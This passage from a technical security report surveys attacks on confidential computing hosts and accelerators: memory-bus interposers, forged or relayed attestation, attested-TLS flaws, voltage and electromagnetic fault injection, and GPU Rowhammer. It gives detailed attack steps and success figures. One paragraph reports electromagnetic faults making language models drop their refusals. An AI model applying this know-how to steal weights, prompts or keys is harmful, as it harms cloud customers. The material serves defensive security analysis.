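2. The host asks the TDX module to turn this page into a new page table for the attacking VM.
3. The module writes empty entries over the page to clear it. The interposer drops these writes, so the old ciphertext stays.
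4. The CPU reads the new table. The key and the address match, so the ciphertext decrypts to the attacker's numbers, and the CPU treats them as genuine translations.

If one of these entries maps the VM's page 5 to physical page 70,000, the VM accesses that physical page whenever it uses page 5, even if the physical page belongs to another customer. The researchers report that this step works every time.

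The attacking VM still lacks the victim's encryption key, so it gets noise when it reads the victim's memory directly, and anything it writes there turns into noise for the victim. In TDX's default mode, logical integrity, the CPU does not detect these writes. The researchers found two ways to exploit this access.

### Switching on debug mode

TDX has a debug mode in which the host can read and write a VM's memory in plaintext. Developers need it for testing, and it is off in production VMs. A single bit in the VM's control data, which TDX stores in encrypted memory, determines whether the mode is on.

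The researchers could not set this bit directly, but they could overwrite the data around it. The new contents decrypt to noise under the victim's key, so the bit comes out as 1 half the time. If it comes out as 0, the attacker can try again. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent tries is

1 − (1/2)ⁿ

which is 50% for one try and about 97% for five. This assumes that a failed try does not crash the victim.

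Once the bit was set, the researchers used the host's debug interface to copy the victim's memory in plaintext, then restored the original control data. The victim kept running and its attestation status did not change, so a customer who requested a new report would see nothing wrong.

Restoring the data does not require the victim's key. If *C* is the original ciphertext, the attacking VM reads it as D_A(C), which is *C* decrypted under the attacker's key *A*. This looks like noise, but writing the same noise back encrypts it again:

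E_A(D_A(C)) = C

The memory then holds exactly what it held before the attack.

### Forging a launch measurement

The second case study needs no victim VM. When a confidential VM starts, the TDX module records a launch measurement, a hash of the VM's initial contents that goes into its attestation reports.

The researchers started their own VM, which could contain any backdoor they chose. The VM's control data is encrypted with the VM's own key, so the false page-table entries let the researchers access that data directly in plaintext. They replaced the launch measurement with that of a legitimate VM. When their VM requested an attestation report, the TDX module returned a valid report with the false measurement.

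TEE.fail also produced false reports, but it needed a stolen signing key. DDRop leaves the key in place and gets the altered machine to sign the false report itself. The attacker can therefore forge reports only on that machine, whereas a stolen key can sign them anywhere.

Intel's stronger mode, called cryptographic integrity, better protects a customer's running VM but does not stop an operator from starting a fake one. In this mode, a VM with the wrong key can no longer tamper with another VM's memory unnoticed, and the researchers demonstrated the debug attack only in the default mode. The forged measurement works in both modes because the attacker changes only data that belongs to their own VM.

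### DDRop on AMD

De Meulemeester and colleagues announced more modest results for AMD. They say DDRop can interfere with VMs protected by SEV-SNP, which may then keep using old memory contents chosen by the attacker. They mention forged attestation only for Intel TDX.

The attack uses functions that a hypervisor needs to move protected memory, so it doesn't require a bug in the victim's software. Moving a page means writing it to a new location, and if that write never reaches memory, the VM may read older data there instead. How much an attacker gains depends on what the VM keeps in memory. Restoring an old password or a revoked permission could be serious, while restoring an old copy of a web page probably wouldn't matter.

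This does not make AMD the safer choice, since BadRAM and Battering RAM both broke SEV-SNP's attestation.

### Who could install the device

De Meulemeester and colleagues list several ways to get the one short visit that DDRop needs:

- A technician, system administrator or contractor with access to the racks could install the interposer.
- Someone could plant an interposer, or swap in a modified memory module, while the server is in transit or being set up.
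- Law enforcement or a government could compel the owner to grant access.

The attacker must also control the host's software and start-up firmware, as the cloud company already does. A government order to the company could provide both kinds of access at once and might also forbid the company from telling its customers.

XCA's *Mior* (2026) presents an attack on SEV-SNP that requires only software, not physical access. The attack redirects the security processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controls, which leaves important protections switched off. The host can then read and change a VM's memory or forge its attestation reports.

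The researchers told Intel and AMD about DDRop before publishing it. The positions the two companies took on TEE.fail in October 2025 would already exclude DDRop.

On a TDX host in its default mode, the debug attack uses an interposer on DDR memory to leak data, which NVIDIA promised in its white papers could not happen.

### What this means for an attached accelerator

None of these experiments involved an accelerator. The following inferences are based on the CPU results and on how an H100 works with its host. They assume the accelerator is genuine and all its links are intact.

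The debug attack would probably expose the session keys, because it copies the confidential VM's memory in plaintext. The operator could then read the keys directly, without TEE.fail's dictionary method, and use them to decrypt any PCIe traffic recorded during that session. Prompts and answers in the VM's memory would be readable even without the keys.

An operator who did not capture the weights during loading might still get them later. The debug interface can write as well as read, so the operator could alter the VM's software and make it fetch the weights back from HBM. The accelerator's firewall would not block this request, because it would come from the VM that the accelerator is supposed to serve.

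The operator could steal a model more simply by using the forged measurement. The operator could attach a genuine H100 to a fake VM and ask the customer's key server for the model's key. The server would receive a valid report from the accelerator and a validly signed report with the expected measurement from the CPU. If it checked nothing else, it would send the key to the operator's VM. Encryption on PCIe and NVLink would not keep the model from the operator, who controls the VM. This attack should work even when the host uses the stronger integrity mode.

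Dropped writes could also corrupt an accelerator's answers. On an H100, the VM decrypts an answer from the bounce buffer and stores it in its private memory. The message counters would expose a dropped write to the bounce buffer, but private memory has no such counter. If the interposer dropped the write to private memory, the VM might use an earlier answer instead. Newer systems that let the accelerator write directly into private memory would have the same problem, however well they encrypted PCIe.

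The interposer sits at one memory module, so the operator would have to get the right data into that module. TEE.fail solved a similar problem by changing the operating system, and an operator could do the same. The inference is stronger for Intel hosts than for AMD hosts because the debug and attestation results come from TDX.

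## Forged and borrowed attestation in deployed services

An operator can obtain a customer's secrets without breaking the encryption if the customer sends them to the wrong machine. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a company that licenses its model by shipping encrypted weights and releasing the key only to a workload with a valid attestation report. Anyone who can fake that report can get the weights, however well the accelerator encrypts its links.

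The TEE.fail researchers tried this on software that real services use.

### A report full of nonsense

Chuang and colleagues used the Provisioning Certification Key they had extracted from an Intel machine, so their forged reports chained to Intel's root certificate. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, says the extraction took about 15 minutes.

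The researchers forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level, UpToDate. A customer who checked the measurements would have rejected that report, but someone who holds the key can copy the expected values into the forgery.

The researchers then attacked dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala for running ordinary applications in TDX confidential VMs. They chose two dstack applications, a tool for hosting Jupyter notebooks (interactive documents that run code) and a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without TEE protection. Chuang and colleagues say they can break TDX's guarantees for every application that relies on dstack.

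### A GPU report from another computer

An Intel key cannot sign for an NVIDIA chip, so the researchers also needed a GPU report. They used a genuine one from a different computer. An operator could deceive a customer in the same way:

1. The customer sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, so that an old report won't be accepted.
2. The operator's unprotected machine forges a CPU report with this nonce and the measurements the customer expects.
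3. The operator forwards the nonce to a genuine H100 somewhere else, perhaps a rented one, and requests a report.
4. The H100 signs a report with the nonce, its firmware measurements and its settings, all of which are accurate.
5. The operator sends both reports to the customer. Each is fresh and leads back to the right maker's root certificate, so the customer sends the prompt or the model key to the unprotected machine.

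The relay works because the GPU's report describes the GPU but doesn't identify the confidential VM that the GPU serves. This is harmless as long as the CPU report is genuine. The driver in a genuine VM agrees on session keys with its GPU, and the VM's software checks that GPU's report before using it. The CPU report shows the customer that this software is running, so the customer can rely on the check. If the operator forges the CPU report, that software may not be running, and nothing in the two reports shows that they came from different computers.

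The H100's encryption still works, but the H100 never receives the customer's data.

An attacker can deceive some services without a borrowed GPU report. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a service that runs AI on users' WhatsApp messages, using AMD CPUs and H100 GPUs. The confidential VM checks the GPU during start-up and shuts down if the check fails. The user's phone verifies the CPU's report and relies on the VM to check the GPU, so a false CPU report would be enough to deceive the phone.

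### BuilderNet and Secret Network

BuilderNet uses TDX machines to assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. Its operators must not see pending transactions, because they could profit by trading ahead of them. Chuang and colleagues showed on a non-production instance that a malicious operator could do this undetected and also extract configuration secrets. Flashbots, which runs BuilderNet services, replied that its attack model already covered such attacks and that the research had not compromised any production system.

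All of Secret Network's validating machines share a single master key. The WireTap researchers joined its test network with a forged report and received the nodes' shared secret seed. In the TEE.fail work, Chuang and colleagues obtained the master key using a private key they had taken from one node's memory traffic. One compromised machine therefore exposed the whole network's confidential data.

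TEE.fail reports no known use of its attack in the wild. This is weak evidence that nobody has used it, because a well-made forgery passes the same checks as a genuine attestation report and gives the victim little sign of the attack.

### Seven ways to link a report to a connection

An operator without a stolen signing key can try to pass off another machine's genuine attestation report as its own. Sardar's group studied this problem in attested TLS. TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, begins with a handshake in which both sides agree on keys, and attested TLS adds an attestation report to that handshake. The customer needs to know that the report describes the machine at the other end of the connection.

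Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, express this requirement as a formula:

Client(ev, x) ∧ Server(ev, y) ⇒ x = y

If the client accepts the report *ev* on a connection with secret *x*, and the server produced *ev* for a connection with secret *y*, the two secrets must be the same. The researchers tested this with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks.

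They tried seven kinds of linking data that a report could include. Four were single values:

- the random number in the client's TLS greeting
- a separate random number for attestation
- the "early exporter", a value derived from the client's greeting
- the server's public key

The other three were combinations of the last three values. An attacker could relay a report in all seven cases.

If the attestation report includes only the client's TLS random number, the attacker can forward that number to a genuine machine and pass its report back to the client without stealing any key. If the report includes the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key, which should exist only inside the confidential VM. With that key, the attacker can complete the handshake while presenting the genuine machine's report.

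TLS encrypts prompts and model keys with the application traffic key, which it derives at the end of the handshake. Sardar (2026), in *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful*, reports that the group's own repair links the attestation report to an earlier handshake key but may be unable to link it to the application traffic key. Sardar recommends attestation after the handshake and believes this could provide the stronger link.

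*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which puts a hash of the server's one-time Diffie-Hellman public key into the attestation report, but only if the key belongs to an active connection in the VM. An attacker who copies the public key still lacks the private key. This looks sound against someone who controls only the network. An operator who taps the host's memory might recover the private key, although nobody has tried this against TLSLatch.

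### Meta's changes

News coverage linked Meta's Private Processing to CVE-2026-33697, a publicly catalogued vulnerability with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. However, NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists the affected product as Cocos AI, a separate confidential computing system, in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. The attacker must first extract the server's temporary TLS key, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-33697*. Sardar lists Meta's system as affected by the same flaw because of its design.

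Meta had already fixed a worse problem, the lack of freshness in its attestation reports. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a 12-week security review, lists this among 28 issues and rates it as one of eight high-severity ones. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the reports contained neither a timestamp nor a random value from the client. Someone who compromised a TEE once could save its report and TLS keys and reuse them indefinitely.

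According to the October 2026 version of Meta's white paper, the VM now creates a new key pair for each connection request, and the attestation report includes hashes that cover the public key and the client's random number. In September, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) had still classed this combination as vulnerable.

The change makes a physical attack much harder. Under the old design, an operator could record the memory bus, spend days working out the key, and then use it for as long as the service accepted the report. Now the operator would have to recover the key while the user's phone waits for the handshake to finish. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from an AMD confidential VM, but nobody has shown that this can be done within seconds.

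Bad randomness could make an attack easier, because the attacker might predict the key instead of extracting it. Sardar and colleagues point out that some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while reporting success. They do not claim that this broke any particular attested connection.

### How the vendors replied

Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* accepts the findings and lists Meta's service, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and the Confidential Computing Consortium's test code as also vulnerable. Oina and Miladinovic say in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* that a new version of Cocos AI links the attestation report to the handshake key. In August 2026, Cocos AI published two more advisories, both with a critical score of 9.1.

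The consortium archived its code in July 2026. Edgeless Systems published an advisory that month and a critical one in August. Another vendor, Privasys, switched to post-handshake attestation in September. The timeline Sardar and colleagues published that month doesn't include an acknowledgement from Meta.

*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, by Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, argues that the researchers broke a particular protocol construction, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. This is a fair description of the result. A better protocol could stop the relaying of genuine reports, but it would not help against a stolen signing key, because the forger can put whatever the protocol requires into the report.

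Sardar and colleagues go too far when they compare severity scores and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. TEE.fail and WireTap have no score in that comparison because the chip makers exclude physical attacks, so it doesn't show that those attacks are less severe.

### One stolen key and many customers

Intel's certificate identifies the machine that a provisioning key belongs to, but many customers accept any up-to-date TDX machine. An attacker who steals a key from one server can therefore deceive customers who have never used that server. This remains possible until Intel revokes the certificate and customers' software applies the revocation. Intel can revoke it only after somebody discovers which machine's key was stolen.

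Forged reports all contain the same machine identifier, so a service that logs these identifiers could notice one machine apparently running in two places, but a customer who sees only one report could not.

An attack that reads data from a single accelerator yields only what that accelerator holds, and the attacker must repeat it on the next card. Suppose a cloud company serves customers on 10,000 machines and a per-machine attack takes 15 minutes, the reported time for TEE.fail. Attacking them all would take

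10,000 × 15 minutes = 2,500 hours

and someone would have to fit equipment to every machine. With a stolen provisioning key, the operator does the physical work once and then routes customers to unprotected machines. DDRop is closer to the per-machine case, because it can forge reports only on the machine that contains the interposer.

The difference matters most for prompts, since one successful attack of either kind is enough to steal the weights.

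### Approved CPUs and proof of location

On the day TEE.fail was disclosed, Phala (2025) acknowledged that attestation alone does not prove where a workload runs, but told customers they remained fully protected. Several blockchain networks responded by restricting which machines could join. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response either already had such restrictions or added them.

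The simplest control is a list of approved CPUs. It blocks reports forged with a key stolen from an unlisted server, because those reports contain that server's identifier. It offers little protection against a cloud company, which can extract a key from one of its own approved servers and forge reports that pass the check.

Trail of Bits found in 2025 that the attestation for Meta's Private Processing was not bound to Meta's own machines. Meta's white paper now lists authorised host identities among the items the company records in a public log kept by Cloudflare. Researchers can inspect those identities, but Meta decides which machines to authorise, and researchers cannot tell from the log whether someone has attached an interposer to one.

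Intel has proposed a more general method, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the cloud company signs a statement that a machine with a particular identifier belongs to its fleet. A factory reset gives the machine a new identifier and invalidates the old statement, so the owner can recover after a key theft. As of June 2026, Intel had not released the tools, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD.

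Microsoft's Azure already signs such evidence for its confidential VMs, while Google did not for its ordinary ones. The Ritual engineer writes that he could run Google's published firmware in his basement and get a report that looks exactly like one from a Google data center.

The Proof of Cloud alliance relies on witnesses to verify that a provider controls a particular machine. It plans to add cryptographic proof and continuous monitoring, but in June 2026 only the human checks were running, and its public register was not yet searchable. Witnesses would have to check each CPU, which is practical for a small network but not for a large cloud.

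Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* and the 2025 paper *Proof of Cloud* both describe Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which adds a TPM as a second root of trust. A TPM is a security module that records what software a machine started. The VM's report includes a hash of the TPM's key, and the customer checks that the VM's measurements match the TPM's. If an attacker combines a genuine report from one machine with TPM evidence from another, the hashes do not match.

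DCEA assumes that the CPU's attestation evidence is trustworthy. An attacker with a stolen Intel key could probably rent a genuine cloud machine, copy the hash of its TPM key into a forged report, and relay the TPM's answers. DCEA's time limits might expose the delay, though less reliably if the attacker's machine is close to the rented one.

| Measure | What it can stop | Whom the customer still has to trust |
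|---|---|---|
| List of approved CPUs | Forgeries made with a key from an unlisted machine | The list's author and everyone with access to the listed machines |
| Platform Ownership Endorsement | Machines that no recognised company vouches for | The company that owns the machine |
| Proof of Cloud, human checks | Machines whose location nobody has checked | The witnesses and the provider |
| DCEA | Genuine reports combined across machines, and altered host software | The data center operator and the makers' keys |

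These measures all rely on the operator to protect the hardware. Flashbots acknowledges this and notes that a dishonest operator could hand endorsed machines to an accomplice without resetting them, or carry out physical attacks itself. *TEE Anchor* also proposes endorsement by an organisation, which has the same limit. The TEE.fail poster advises that users "must ensure they trust their cloud". The measures mainly help customers who trust a large cloud company and fear an impostor.

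### Linking the CPU and GPU reports

A customer could try to stop the GPU relay by making both chips sign the same value. If *n* is the customer's nonce and *K* is the VM's public key, the customer could require both reports to contain

b = H(n, K)

where *H* is a hash function. A GPU report made for another VM would then contain the wrong value. This works if the CPU report is genuine. An operator who forges the CPU report knows both *n* and *K*, so it can compute *b* and ask a distant H100 to sign it. The H100 has no way of knowing where the number came from.

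With a stronger link, the GPU's report would identify the VM that shares the GPU's session keys. This would stop a forger who has no suitable GPU from borrowing a report. It would hardly hinder a cloud operator, which has plenty of GPUs and could connect a genuine one to a fake VM.

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 combines NVIDIA CPUs and accelerators in a rack that a customer can attest as a whole. If the rack's report reliably lists which chips belong together, an operator can no longer add a report from a GPU in another building. The customer also no longer depends on an Intel or AMD key. But the Vera CPU needs signing keys too, and no published experiment has tested whether an interposer on its memory could extract them. A rack-wide report also would not show who controls the building.

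Graphcore's experimental IPU needs no TEE on the host, so a forged CPU report would not give the operator the customer's keys.

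## Fault injection experiments on processors and graphics memory

Fault injection makes a processor err at a moment useful to the attacker, whereas the attacks on memory buses and attestation reports leave the processor working correctly. Encrypting PCIe or NVLink traffic doesn't prevent fault injection, because the fault happens inside the chip, where the data is already plaintext.

The operator may not even have to wait for a customer's data. An H100 checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware when it starts. Greatly simplified, start-up code of this kind does four things:

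1. Load the firmware.
2. Check its signature.
3. If the signature is wrong, stop.
4. Run the firmware.

If a fault makes the processor skip step 3, the operator can run their own firmware without forging a signature or knowing any key. That firmware could later copy whatever the accelerator decrypts.

### Four ways to disturb a chip

A chip's logic has to settle on a result before the next tick of the clock, when storage cells record it. If the supply voltage drops for an instant, the logic slows down and a cell may record a wrong value. A clock tick that comes too early can cause the same error. *SoK* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, cites experiments in which the two methods produced identical faults.

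An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil induces a current in one area of the chip, so it can disturb that area without affecting the rest. A laser is even more precise and can flip a single bit, but its light has to reach the silicon.

| Method | What the attacker must reach | Equipment | Success rate in one experiment | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | Power circuits on the board | $50 to $600 | 1.4% (voltage or clock) | A crash |
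| Clock | The clock signal | $50 to $600 | 1.4% (voltage or clock) | A crash |
| Electromagnetic pulse | The chip's surface, usually without its heatsink | $4,000 to over $10,000 | About 2% | A crash, overheating or damage from a strong pulse |
| Laser | The bare silicon | $500 to over $50,000 | Nearly 100% | Ruining the chip while opening the package |

The costs and success rates are Liu and colleagues' estimates. The rates come from different experiments on different chips, so they are only a rough guide.

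Manipulating the supply voltage looks like the most practical way to inject faults into a data-center accelerator, because the operator already controls the power supply and doesn't have to open the package. Electromagnetic injection would require placing a coil close to a chip that can draw 700 watts and needs its heatsink. Laser injection requires opening the package, which is risky, and very small transistors make it harder to hit a single bit. Liu and colleagues report single-bit faults on chips with 45-nanometre features, though with some limitations, and the H100's features are much finer.

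### One success in a thousand tries

Most faults do nothing or crash the chip. Suppose one try in 1,000 has the desired effect, and each try takes ten seconds including the restart. The average time to success is

1,000 × 10 seconds = 10,000 seconds ≈ 2.8 hours

The chance that the first *n* tries all fail is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% after 1,000 tries and 5% after about 3,000. An unlucky attacker might therefore need a little over eight hours.

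A server full of accelerators takes longer to restart. At five minutes a try, the average time to success rises to about three and a half days, which is still short for an operator that keeps the machine for months. If the operator needs only one valid identity key, from any card, it can attack 100 cards at once. At ten seconds a try, the first success would then take about two minutes on average.

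This arithmetic favours attacks at start-up, when the attacker only has to restart after a failed attempt. A crash while a customer's model is running wipes HBM and the session keys, and the customer would notice a service that crashed hundreds of times a day.

### Two boot attacks from 2021

*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on NVIDIA's Tegra X2, a chip with a CPU and a GPU that Tesla and Mercedes have used in cars. The chip contained a hidden start-up program that NVIDIA used for factory testing. Fuses (tiny one-time switches that store settings permanently) disabled this program in finished products.

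The researchers briefly cut the chip's voltage, which made it evaluate those fuses incorrectly. Through the hidden program, they then ran their own code with the highest privileges and read the protected start-up code and the keys that decrypt later firmware. The first successes came after about eight hours, but once the researchers knew the right timing, the attack took less than ten seconds. It didn't change the chip permanently, but Bittner and colleagues point out that a small device hidden on the board could repeat the fault at every start.

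NVIDIA reproduced the experiment and confirmed that the X2 and earlier Tegra chips were vulnerable. It said that all newer Tegra chips had countermeasures.

Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, used a voltage fault to attack the AMD Secure Processor, a small processor inside AMD's CPUs that manages the memory keys of confidential VMs and signs their attestation reports. The fault made the processor's start-up code accept the attacker's public key in place of AMD's, so the processor then accepted any firmware the attacker had signed. The attack needed a $30 controller and a $12 flash chip programmer.

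The attack worked on server CPUs from all three generations that then supported SEV, Zen 1 to Zen 3. Each attempt took 3.14 seconds, and the average time to a success ranged from 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 to 46.5 minutes on Zen 3. In the final series on Zen 3, about 0.13% of attempts succeeded. The successes were unevenly spread, so the average times aren't a reliable upper limit on how long a success takes. Preparing the Zen 3 system took less than four hours, and the controller was small enough to hide inside a server.

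With altered firmware, the host could ignore a customer's ban on debugging and decrypt the memory of a running VM, including any accelerator session keys in it. The VM's attestation would still succeed, because its launch measurement doesn't cover that firmware.

Buhren and Krachenfels also extracted the secrets behind the CPU's signing keys, which is worse for customers elsewhere. AMD had designed SEV-SNP so that a firmware update would replace a leaked key. Simplified to one firmware component, the chip starts from a burned-in secret *s* and computes the secret for version *v* by applying a one-way hash function *H* repeatedly:

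s_v = H applied (255 − v) times to s

Firmware version 10 gets a secret that has been through 245 rounds of hashing. It can compute the secret for version 9 with one more round, but it can't compute the secret for version 11, because reversing the hash is impractical. If version 10's secret leaks, AMD can release version 11 and customers can refuse reports from older versions.

The researchers set their firmware's version number to 255, the highest possible. The start-up code then released secrets from which they computed the Zen 3 chip's signing keys for every possible firmware version. No firmware update would have helped, though AMD could still have revoked the certificates of a chip it knew to be compromised.

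The H100's attestation key also depends partly on its firmware measurements. If the chip measured altered firmware correctly, the customer would see an unfamiliar hash. The AMD result suggests that this protection fails if a fault gives the attacker control before the measurement or exposes the burned-in secret. Whether either is possible on an H100 depends on start-up code that NVIDIA hasn't published.

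The AMD results only go up to Zen 3, which is now several CPU generations old and one generation older than the processors in the H100 server that Gu and colleagues studied. They don't show whether a current EPYC would resist the same attack.

### A fault attack on the A100's silicon

Researchers do not appear to have published a fault attack on an H100 or a data-center Blackwell accelerator. The closest result is on the A100, the H100's predecessor.

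In 2021 NVIDIA sold a cryptocurrency-mining card called the CMP 170HX. It contains the same GA100 chip as the A100, but NVIDIA had restricted its computing power and let it use only 8 GB of its memory. *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, November 2026) showed that a voltage fault lets the card's owner blow fuses of their choice. This effectively turned the card into an 80 GB A100. It ran about 1.2 times as fast as a real A100, because NVIDIA leaves some working cores switched off in every A100 it sells.

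Leong (2026), in *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU*, describes an $8 hack that unlocks 80 GB of memory on a card sold with 8 GB. Ernicke reports in *Nvidia-Mining-GPU* that the full 80 GB worked on nine of the ten cards examined. Other owners have reproduced the result with a hobbyist's circuit board, according to *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (Popular AI, 2026).

This shows that a cheap voltage attack can work on a large, complicated, power-hungry accelerator, but not that an operator could steal a customer's model. The A100 lacks the H100's confidential mode, and Kate wrote settings into fuses rather than reading secrets out of them. Writing to fuses can still be dangerous, since the Tegra X2 relied on them to keep its factory program closed. An operator might be able to reopen the H100's debugging functions if the H100 relies on fuses in the same way and has the same flaw, but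 it isn't known whether either is true.

In its 2023 article on the H100, NVIDIA wrote that its earlier GPU generations had "fault injection countermeasures". If the A100 had any, they didn't protect its fuses from this attack.

### The same card, unlocked without a fault

Two months earlier, a software attack had compromised the mining card. MRMCD's *FACEB13D exploit* (2026), a talk at a German computer conference, describes how the exploit's developers enabled 64 GB of memory and 200 trillion calculations a second through the firmware alone.

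NVIDIA shipped each piece of firmware in a production version and a test version, with different keys. The test version used deterministic encryption that didn't vary with the address, so the padding at the end of each block of code showed up as a repeating pattern. The developers knew the padding's plaintext, so they could check guesses at the key against its ciphertext. The test key was a simple rearrangement of a well-known constant.

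The researchers could now read the test firmware, which was identical to the production firmware once decrypted. They found that one of its programs, which runs on the card's security processor, loads a signature from the host without checking its length. An oversized signature overwrote the program's working memory and let them take control. They then unlocked the registers that limited the card.

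The attack exploited a single missing length check and never broke the signature check itself. The card's owner controlled all of its inputs and could examine the firmware for as long as necessary. A cloud operator is in the same position with an H100. NVIDIA can fix a flaw like this with new firmware, and an H100 customer can refuse an attestation report that shows an old version. Flaws in a chip's permanent start-up code, like the one on the Tegra X2, are much harder to repair.

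Popular AI says owners can undo the software change, whereas the voltage attack alters the card for good.

### Faults while a model is running

A fault can also change what a model does after a normal start. In *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) aimed electromagnetic pulses at two small NVIDIA computers for robots, the Jetson Orin Nano and the Jetson AGX Thor. Both encrypt their memory by default but don't check its integrity.

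The pulses corrupted data on its way to or from memory without crashing the machine. Small language models then answered harmful requests that they normally refuse, and a robot arm controlled by an Orin Nano lunged at its operator. On the Thor, a single pulse during loading wiped out a chosen layer of a model and reduced refusals by about half or more. The damage lasted until someone reloaded the model, and the copy on disk was unchanged.

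The Thor's GPU belongs to the Blackwell generation, but its memory is in separate chips on the board. An H100's HBM is inside the package, under a large heatsink, and has error correction. Nobody has shown that the attack works on an H100. If it did, attestation probably wouldn't reveal it, because the attestation report doesn't cover the weights in memory.

Corrupting a model doesn't reveal its weights, but some faults can. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026), which tested electromagnetic pulses on a packaged AI accelerator, cites work by Breier and colleagues that recovered a network's parameters by flipping signs. In the simplest case, a part of the network computes

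y = w·x + b

and a fault flips the sign of the product, giving y′ = −w·x + b. An attacker who knows *x* and sees both results can solve for the weight:

w = (y − y′) / 2x

If x = 2, y = 7 and y′ = −5, then w = 12/4 = 3.

Recovering weights one at a time through fault injection is practical for a very small network. At ten seconds per weight, a model with 8 billion weights would take about 2,500 years even if every attempt succeeded. An operator who wants to steal a large model would do much better to attack the firmware checks once and copy all the weights together.

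### Rowhammer on graphics memory

Software can cause faults too. Dynamic memory (DRAM) stores each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program opens one row repeatedly, which makes neighbouring rows leak charge, and some of their bits flip before the regular refresh restores the charge. The attacker only has to run a program that reads the right addresses quickly enough.

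*GPUHammer* (2025) showed the effect on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. The researchers found only eight bit flips in the four memory banks they reported, but one well-placed flip was enough to ruin an image-recognition model. Its weights were 16-bit numbers, in which the top bit of the exponent multiplies the value by 2¹⁶. Flipping this bit turns a weight of 0.5 into

0.5 × 65,536 = 32,768

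One such flip cut a model's accuracy from about 80% to less than 0.1%.

According to *BlockJack* (2026), GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, all presented in spring 2026, used Rowhammer on the GPU's page tables to give the attacker's program access to everyone's data. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) stole cryptographic keys and language-model weights from other programs on the same card. They also took over the host, even with its IOMMU switched on.

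NVIDIA recommended error-correcting code (ECC), which seemed an adequate defence. For every 16 bytes, the cards store one extra byte, which they use to repair a single flipped bit or detect two. The early attacks caused so few flips that two almost never landed in the same 16 bytes.

Earlier attacks opened the rows next to the target no more often than the decoy rows they needed to divert the memory's built-in defence. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) greatly increased the number of bit flips by opening the rows next to the target several times as often.

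| Attack on the RTX A6000 | Bit flips per GB, ECC off | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined a model's accuracy |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Stolen keys and weights; control of the host, with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Altered page tables; accounts differ on control of the host |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the host, even with ECC on |

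GDDRHammer doesn't lead to full control of the host, according to heise online's *GPUBreach*, but the GPUThor paper says it does when the IOMMU is off.

GPUThor also caused bit flips on the A4000, A4500 and A5000. The A5000 had the most, about 378,000 per GB. On the A6000, the time for a complete attack without ECC fell from almost 22 hours to about a minute.

With ECC on, GPUThor exploits two weaknesses. Three bit flips within 16 bytes can look like a single error, so ECC flips a fourth, correct bit and reports no problem. Two flips raise an alarm, but the GPU keeps running programs for up to 10 milliseconds, and the attack needs less than 1 millisecond of that time. Finding suitable bits took four days, and the attack then took less than two minutes. The two-flip attack gives control of the host only if the IOMMU is off, while the three-flip attack, which relies on a rarer error, works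 even with it on.

An attacker who only wanted to cause trouble could crash the ECC-protected A6000 about once an hour.

### What carries over to HBM and to an operator

The vulnerable cards all use GDDR6, whereas data-center accelerators use HBM. GPUHammer caused no bit flips on an A100, and GPUThor caused none on an A30, which has the same silicon and also uses HBM. GPUThor also failed on newer GDDR6 cards, so memory type alone doesn't explain which cards are vulnerable.

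HBM is not inherently immune. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) tested a related effect on four HBM2 chips without refreshing them for one to four seconds. Repeated access caused 1.6 to 2.4 times as many flips as leaving the chips idle. These conditions were far easier for an attacker than normal operation, since GDDR6, for example, refreshes every row within 32 milliseconds. Lin and colleagues note in GPUBreach that NVIDIA's security notice lists Hopper and Blackwell among the generations that may be affected.

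The H100's HBM3 also corrects errors inside the memory chips. According to GPUHammer, this will probably hide single bit flips and make attacks harder, though several flips close together could still defeat it. GPUThor has since shown that an attacker can produce such clusters in GDDR6.

Confidential mode blocks these attacks in a different way, by preventing the operator from starting programs on the GPU. The attacks all require the attacker to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, but in confidential mode the whole accelerator belongs to one confidential VM. An operator who took over that VM could read the weights directly and wouldn't need Rowhammer.

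The operator can still send read requests over PCIe, but the accelerator's firewall limits them to memory outside the protected region. To flip a protected bit, the operator would need to access a row next to a protected one and open it rapidly. On the A6000, the researchers had to open one row at least 12,300 times within one refresh period, while also opening the decoy rows. No published experiment has tried this from the host against an accelerator in confidential mode. GPU Rowhammer is a serious problem for customers who share a card, but it is currently one of the weaker threats from an operator.

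### Detectors, repeated checks and a second root of trust

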